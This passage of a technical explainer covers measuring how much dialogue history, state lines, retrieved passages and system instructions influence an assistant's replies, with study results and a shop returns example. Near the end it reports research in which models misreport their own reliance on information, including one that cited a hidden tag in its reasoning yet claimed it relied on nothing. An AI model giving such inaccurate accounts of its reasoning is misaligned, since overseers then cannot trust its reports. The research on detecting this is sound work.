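The researchers tested the method on conversations in which assistants used tools, from two collections called ConFETTI and TauBench. Source recall is the proportion of original sources that a method finds. With average attention as the scoring method, it rose from 11–38% to 82–94%:

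| Model | ConFETTI, one pass | ConFETTI, repeated | TauBench, one pass | TauBench, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.6% | 92.6% | 18.6% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.6% | 94.1% | 16.0% | 88.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 37.5% | 91.6% | 15.6% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28.0% | 89.5% | 11.4% | 82.5% |

Along with recall, a measure that penalizes irrelevant turns improved, from 24% to 68% for Llama on TauBench. The second measure is useful because following more turns would raise recall even if many of them were irrelevant. The exact links between turns were harder to recover, and the same model reached 52.5% on a similar measure for links.

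AttnTrace was usually much worse than average attention at recovering the links, although it was the most accurate method in its developers' tests on planted text. Finding a planted instruction is a different task from tracing information that the assistant has reworded several times.

The reference answers came mostly from language models. GPT-5.4 chose the statements to trace, favoring specific facts such as dates and amounts, and four OpenAI models independently mapped the sources of each one. Three of the researchers reviewed the first model's maps for 100 statements, and the other three models then worked from improved instructions. A majority vote among those three determined the final answers. People settled the 1.1% of cases in which no two models' maps matched closely enough, but no person drew a complete map from scratch.

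High recall therefore means agreement with a plausible account of where the information came from. It doesn't show that the response depended on those turns. Repeated tracing raised source recall on TauBench from 39.8% to 76.5% even when the researchers replaced attention with a measure of text similarity, which uses nothing from inside the model being studied. Much of the gain thus comes from following the conversation backward step by step, whatever the scoring method.

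GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant's side of the TauBench conversations, so the attention in the table came from models that hadn't written the text. The researchers also had Llama and Qwen rewrite the assistant's turns, then used each model to trace the words it had written. Repeated tracing again did much better, but this test included only conversations that stayed close to the originals. Conversations without tools remain untested.

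The result maps the sources, but its link scores are not shares. CAGE, which passes credit back through earlier statements, comes closer to dividing up influence. With either method, the investigator should confirm an important path by changing the source and letting the assistant rewrite everything after it. If the insurance entry in turn 9 were changed to "none" and the assistant still promised a refund, the path would be wrong or incomplete.

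### When the state line repeats the history

A state line, such as "topic: returns; item: headphones; purchased: 20 days ago", is also a restatement. Software or a model usually writes it from the earlier turns, so the state and the history contain much of the same information. One-sentence summaries worked well in the tests by Huang and colleagues, which suggests that a short restatement can often replace a much longer text.

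Suppose the customer's next message is "Is it too late to send them back?" The purchase date is now only in the history and the state line. For the target "you can still return them", adding either one to the rest of the prompt raises the log-probability by 20, and adding both also raises it by 20:

| Score | History | State line |
|---|---|---|
| Segment alone | 20 | 20 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
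| Shapley value | 10 | 10 |

Removing both together lowers the log-probability by 20, so the shop can drop either one but not both.

The overlap is rarely this complete. If the history adds 20, the state line adds 17 and both together add 21, the leave-one-out scores are 4 for the history and 1 for the state line. The history scores 4 because it contains information that the state line leaves out, perhaps that the customer has already started a return.

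Density, the Shapley value per token, exaggerates the state line's importance. If the state line has 15 tokens, the history has 1,500, and each has a Shapley value of 10, the state line's density is 100 times as high. These scores also apply only to this target. A state line that records the purchase date doesn't help when the customer asks what the assistant promised them earlier.

### Testing a wrong or outdated state line

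When the state line and the history agree, the model's reply can't reveal which one it would follow if they differed. The investigator can find out by changing the state line while the history stays the same. In the example, the state line would give the purchase as 45 days ago, which is past the 30-day limit, while the history still gives 20 days. Changing the history alone, and then both, completes the test. The results might be:

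| History | State line | Probability that the reply accepts the return |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 20 days | 0.97 |
| 20 days | 45 days | 0.30 |
| 45 days | 20 days | 0.75 |
| 45 days | 45 days | 0.04 |

The model mostly follows the state line when it disagrees with the history. Changing only the state line lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.30, whereas changing only the history lowers it to 0.75. These are drops of 4.3 and 2.4 on the logit scale, so the state line has nearly twice the effect of the history, even though the two had equal Shapley values when they agreed.

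The wrong value should be one that could occur in practice. State lines often go wrong because the software fails to update them, so the value from an earlier turn is a good choice. If the customer first asked about delivery and then about returns, the investigator can leave the topic as "delivery" and see whether the assistant answers the wrong question. The history should be complete, including the customer's change of subject.

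As in other swap tests, the investigator should change every copy of the date in the history, compare the result with a harmless rewording such as "purchased: twenty days ago", and keep the state line under the same role marker and in the same position. The investigator should also read the replies, because the model may respond to the conflicting dates with a question to the customer about the date instead of using one of them.

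These tests measure the state line's direct effect, but in a working system, a change in the conversation usually changes the state line too. To measure the full effect of something the customer said, the investigator should edit that message, let the software write a new state line from the edited history, and then generate the reply. If the reply still reflects the old message, the investigator should check whether the software updated the state line.

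## Judging whether the model relies on what it should

In the state-line test, the assistant mostly followed the state line when it conflicted with the history. That is good if the shop's software keeps the state line up to date and bad if it doesn't, but the measured probabilities are the same either way. Shares likewise measure only how much each segment influenced a response. An investigator can judge whether that influence is right only after deciding what the response should depend on.

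### Deciding what the answer should depend on

The investigator should make this decision before seeing any scores, because it is easy to find a justification for almost any result afterward. It also has to be made separately for each kind of request. The shop might write:

| Customer's request | The reply should depend on | It should not depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Can I still return these headphones? | The limit in the current policy and the purchase date in the order record | The limit as the assistant stated it earlier |
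| What did you tell me about returns? | The assistant's earlier replies | The current policy, except to correct a mistake |
| What does noise canceling do? | A product page or general knowledge from training | The returns policy |
| Can you make an exception for me? | The instructions on exceptions | An unchecked claim that another employee agreed |

The most useful requirements specify what should happen when the prompt changes. For example, it is easy to test whether the reply says 14 days when the policy's limit is changed to 14 days. Requiring the passage to have a share of at least 50% is hard to defend, because shares also depend on factors unrelated to whether the reply is sound. In an earlier example, the passage's share fell from 97% to 54% only because a newer model had learned the policy in training.

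How much a model should rely on a passage can depend on the instruction, even when the question and the passage are the same. In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) tested five models with two instructions. The first was to answer strictly from the passage, and the second was to treat the passage as possibly misleading and give the factually correct answer. If the passage contains a false claim, repeating it is correct under the first instruction and a mistake under the second.

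Their method changes how much a model relies on a passage to suit the instruction. It compares the model's predictions under three kinds of prompt: the original, one that tells the model to follow the passage, and one without the passage. Where the last two disagree about the next token, the method adjusts the original prediction:

new probability ∝ original probability × (probability following the passage / probability without it)^λ

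A positive λ makes the model rely more on the passage, and a negative λ makes it rely more on what it learned in training. Suppose the model gives "30" and "14" a probability of 0.5 each with the original prompt. It gives "30" a probability of 0.8 when it follows the passage and 0.2 without it, while "14" gets 0.2 and 0.8. With λ = 0.5, the new probability of "30" is 0.8, and with λ = −0.5 it is 0.2.

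The method initially sets its preference for the passage to 0.9 under the strict instruction and 0.3 under the other, then adjusts it according to how confident each prediction is. On questions with false passages, it raised the rate of factually correct answers by up to 65.4 percentage points over ordinary retrieval. Treating every low passage share as a fault would have meant counting many of these improvements as failures.

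### Influence, support and correctness

A passage can influence a reply without supporting it, and it can support a reply that is false. The investigator therefore has to check influence, support and correctness separately. The shop's assistant could produce any of these mismatches:

| Passage influenced the reply | Passage supports the reply | Reply is correct | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The passage is an outdated policy with a 14-day limit, and the assistant repeats it |
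| Yes | No | Yes | The assistant mistakes a 30-day delivery limit for the returns limit, which is also 30 days |
| Yes | No | No | The assistant reads "return within 30 days of delivery" as a promise to deliver within 30 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | The model learned the 30-day limit in training and would have given it anyway |
| No | Yes | No | The model learned the same outdated limit that the passage contains |
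| No | No | Yes | The search step returned a page about headphones, and the model gave the right limit from memory |

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction for citations in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, even if the statement is false. They call it faithful only if the document is among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. *Advancing ESG Intelligence*, a 2026 paper on an assistant for sustainable finance, uses the same three conditions for faithfulness.

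One example is a question about the capital of Germany. One document states that Berlin is the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that can answer without the documents may still cite either one, and may cite the second only because it contains the word "Berlin".

In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a smaller model and found lower rates. They also showed why such figures need a baseline. In one version of the test, they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Between 79% and 90% of the new answers cited that passage, but all of the original answers had cited it too, so the high rate isn't evidence that the planted words caused the citations.

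Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. On one set of questions, 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of the agents' citations were to the planted words, compared with 14.0% of the original model's. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so rewarding correct answers did not make citations much more faithful.

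A passage can also strongly influence an answer and make it worse. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) used only questions that GPT-4o or Llama-3.1 had answered correctly without any documents. With false documents, GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer in 56.8% of cases and Llama-3.1 in 56.3%. With clean documents, they still did so in 37.8% and 41.7% of cases, so the false content accounts for only about 19 points of the effect for GPT-4o and 15 for Llama-3.1.

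### Using influential text to check an answer

If the text that most influenced a statement doesn't support it, the statement may well be wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether a model could use ContextCite scores to check its own answers in this way. Llama-3-8B answered 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a set of Google searches with Wikipedia articles as sources. For each answer, ContextCite used 256 runs to find the highest-scoring sentences.

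The researchers then gave the same model only those sentences, or, for HotpotQA, the short documents that contained them. They asked whether the answer followed from this text and used the probability of "yes" as a verification score. To see how well the score separated correct answers from incorrect ones, they calculated its AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing. The changes compared with giving the model the full text were:

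| Top sentences used | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.0% | – |
| 2 | +3.3% | – |
| 4 | +1.4% | +2.5% |
| 8 | +1.5% | +4.8% |
| 16 | +1.2% | +3.3% |
| 32 | – | +1.4% |
| 64 | – | +1.2% |
| 128 | – | −0.4% |

The gains are modest, and even the best AUROC was below 0.75. The experiment compared the most influential sentences only with the full text, so it doesn't show whether the model needed those sentences or would have done as well with any short, relevant selection.

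This check works best for finding misread passages. It can't detect an outdated policy, because the outdated text supports the answer. It can also reject a true statement that the model made from memory, because the high-scoring text may not contain support for it.

### Sorting sentences by what they rest on

Some sentences in a reply need no support from a retrieved passage. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had people sort the sentences of 1,200 responses from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3 models into four groups.

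| Sentence rests on | Definition | Example | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query | Repeats or rephrases the question without adding a claim | "You're asking about the significance of Newton's First Law of Motion" | 0.6% |
| Retrieved passages | The passages fully or partly support it | A network hub repeats everything it receives | 87.0% |
| The response itself | Follows only from earlier sentences in the response | A calculation of the calories in an Oreo without its filling | 9.3% |
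| The model's knowledge | Can't be found in or inferred from the other three | The formula of phenol, when the passages give only its molar mass | 3.1% |

Three people classified each sentence independently, and their agreement was 0.980 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An automated version using GPT-4o also did well at identifying which sentences needed citations, with an average F1 score of 0.957 out of 1.

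These groups help decide what to require of each sentence. A calculation, for example, needs a source for its numbers but not a passage of its own. But the annotators judged only the text and did not test what had influenced the model. If a model answers from memory and a passage happens to agree, the sentence is counted as based on the passage. The models could therefore have relied on memory much more often than 3.1% of the time.

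Parts of a sentence can also come from different sources. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a sentence compares a network hub with a switch, but a passage supports only the part about the hub. Their rules still classify the whole sentence as coming from retrieved passages, but lower the rating of its citation.

The second sentence of the shop's reply, "You bought the headphones 20 days ago, so you can still return them", has a similar problem. It combines the policy's limit with a date the customer supplied. Attributing the whole sentence to retrieved passages would hide that nobody had checked the date. The shop should check each claim separately.

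### Whether the model can report its own reliance

Asking a model what it relied on is much easier than running these tests, but the answers were unreliable in the October 2026 removal test by Zhou and colleagues. The eleven frontier models' self-reports about user suggestions had balanced accuracies of only 0.50 to 0.66, where 0.50 is chance. Nine models usually failed to mention suggestions that had influenced their responses, and the other two often credited suggestions that had made no difference.

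A model may accurately report the influence of one kind of information but not another. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited only 8% of the user suggestions that influenced its answers, but it credited 92% of the influential answer keys in the system prompt and none of those that had no influence. When the system prompt instead contained a neutral note with an answer, the model credited the note in every case where it had influence and in 96% of cases where it had none.

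Clearer instructions didn't solve the problem. The researchers told three open models to name only information whose removal would have changed their answer. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.56 for Qwen3-8B but fell from 0.80 to 0.76 for Qwen3-14B.

CREDIT, the training method that raised Qwen3-8B to 0.86, worked much better. It takes answers the model has already written, corrects only the final line, where the model names its sources, and trains the model on the corrected answers. Three other open models reached 0.85 to 0.90.

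Part of this success comes from an easy pattern. When a model gives a wrong answer that the user suggested, the suggestion has almost always influenced it. Among all answers that agreed with the suggestion, right or wrong, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.77. The researchers examined 50 cases in which the suggestion was wrongly credited with influence, and in 48 of them the model would have given the same answer without it.

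An accurate statement in a model's reasoning may not reach the user either. In one case, a hidden tag gave Fidel Castro as the leader whom Ramón Mercader assassinated. Without the tag, the trained model answered Leon Trotsky all four times. With it, the model's reasoning cited the tag as its source, but its final answer was "Fidel Castro" and included a statement that it had relied on nothing. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influences in its reasoning, it scored 0.74 in its reasoning but only 0.50 in its final answers.

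CREDIT barely helped with notes in the system prompt, where Qwen3-8B went from 0.62 to 0.63. With a neutrally worded note that gave a wrong answer, the trained model was right only 1% of the time, but it credited such notes in only 2% of the cases where they influenced its answer. The training examples didn't include system-prompt notes, and the researchers haven't tested whether adding them would help. For now, this is a serious weakness for the shop, because its instructions are in the system prompt.

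Even with a perfect score, a report of "none" wouldn't show that the model ignored the information, because a model can use information internally without changing its answer. Zhou and colleagues count a suggestion as non-influential if it makes the model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway.

An auditor who can rerun the model will get a more accurate answer by running it once more without the information than by asking it. This single extra run matched the four-run labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. That figure is somewhat optimistic because the extra run was one of the four, but it is still far above what the frontier models achieved when reporting on themselves.

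### What common patterns may mean

A pattern of shares and errors usually has several possible causes, so its main use is to suggest the next test:

| Pattern | Possible causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Low passage share, correct answer | The model already knew the fact, another segment repeats it, or the model guessed | Ask the question alone, then change the fact everywhere in the prompt |
| High passage share, wrong answer | The passage is wrong or outdated, or the model misread it | Read the highest-scoring sentences and compare them with a trusted source |
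| High history share, wrong answer | The model copied its own mistake, accepted a customer's claim or used an old record | Score the history by author, correct the original error and regenerate the later replies |
| Low instruction share, broken rule | The rule is missing from the saved prompt, conflicts with another rule or has too little effect | Check the saved prompt, then compare replies with and without the rule |
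| Low instruction share, rule kept | The model follows the rule by default or copies the style of its earlier replies | Remove the instructions at the start of a new conversation |
| High instruction share, wrong fact | The instructions affected mainly the style, or they contain the wrong fact | Score only the words that state the fact |
| All scores close to zero | The question or the model's training was enough, or the segments repeat one another | Remove all the scored segments together |

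Suppose the dialogue history has a 70% share of a reply that gives the wrong returns limit. If the assistant copied the limit from its own earlier reply, shortening the history may fix the problem. But if the wrong limit came from the shop's records, a shorter history would only hide the error until the software retrieved the record again.

### The verdict on the returns example

Suppose the shop had required the limit to come from the current policy, and the reply to consist of two formal sentences that cite it. The reply satisfies the instructions, and the passage supports the 30-day limit. From the eight removal runs, the investigator could write:

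The reply agrees with the current policy if the customer bought the headphones 20 days ago. The instructions, passage and history together raised its log-probability by 42. The Shapley values assign 40% of this gain to the passage, 31% to the instructions and 29% to the history. Removing only the passage lowers the log-probability by 10, while removing both the passage and the history lowers it by 32, so the history can replace much of what the passage contributes. These results don't show whether the passage or the history supplied "30 days", or whether the assistant would follow a new limit. They also don't measure the influence of the purchase date, because the question stayed in the prompt throughout.

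The investigator could not write that the assistant relied on the policy for 40% of its answer. The 40% is a share of the gain for the exact wording of the whole reply, including its formal style. The requirement concerns only the limit, and a changed-fact test can check it directly. The investigator would change the limit to 14 days, first only in the passage and then in the history as well:

| Only the passage says 14 days | Both say 14 days | Verdict |
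|---|---|---|
| Reply says 14 days | Reply says 14 days | The assistant follows the current policy, as required |
| Reply says 30 days | Reply says 14 days | The assistant follows its earlier reply over the current policy |
| Reply says 30 days | Reply says 30 days | The assistant probably keeps to a limit it learned in training |

All three outcomes can occur with a passage share of 40% in the original measurement. The investigator should also check the rest of the reply. With a 14-day limit, the assistant should refuse the return, so a reply that gives the new limit but still accepts the headphones fails in a different way.

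### A checklist for reporting or reviewing a breakdown

1. **Requirement.** State what the reply should depend on for this kind of request, and confirm that someone wrote this down before seeing the scores.
2. **Model and text.** Identify the exact model, save the full prompt and response, and state whether the scored model wrote the response.
3. **Measurement.** Describe the segments, their lengths, the target words, the scoring method and the replacement text.
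4. **Scores.** Give the total gain and each score with its sign before giving any percentages. With up to four segments, print the gain for every combination.
5. **Repeated information.** List facts that appear in more than one segment, and report what happens when all the copies are removed.
6. **Support and correctness.** For each important claim, record whether the prompt supports it and whether it is true. Name the source used to check its truth.
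7. **Changed facts.** Report whether the reply followed each change, and compare the results with those for a harmless rewording.
8. **Reliability.** Include the checks on the scores themselves, and give error bars for any claim about more than one response.
9. **Self-reports.** Label the model's own account as a self-report, and don't use it as the only evidence of influence.
10. **Verdict.** For each requirement, state whether the model met it, failed it or still needs a test, and name the result that supports this conclusion.
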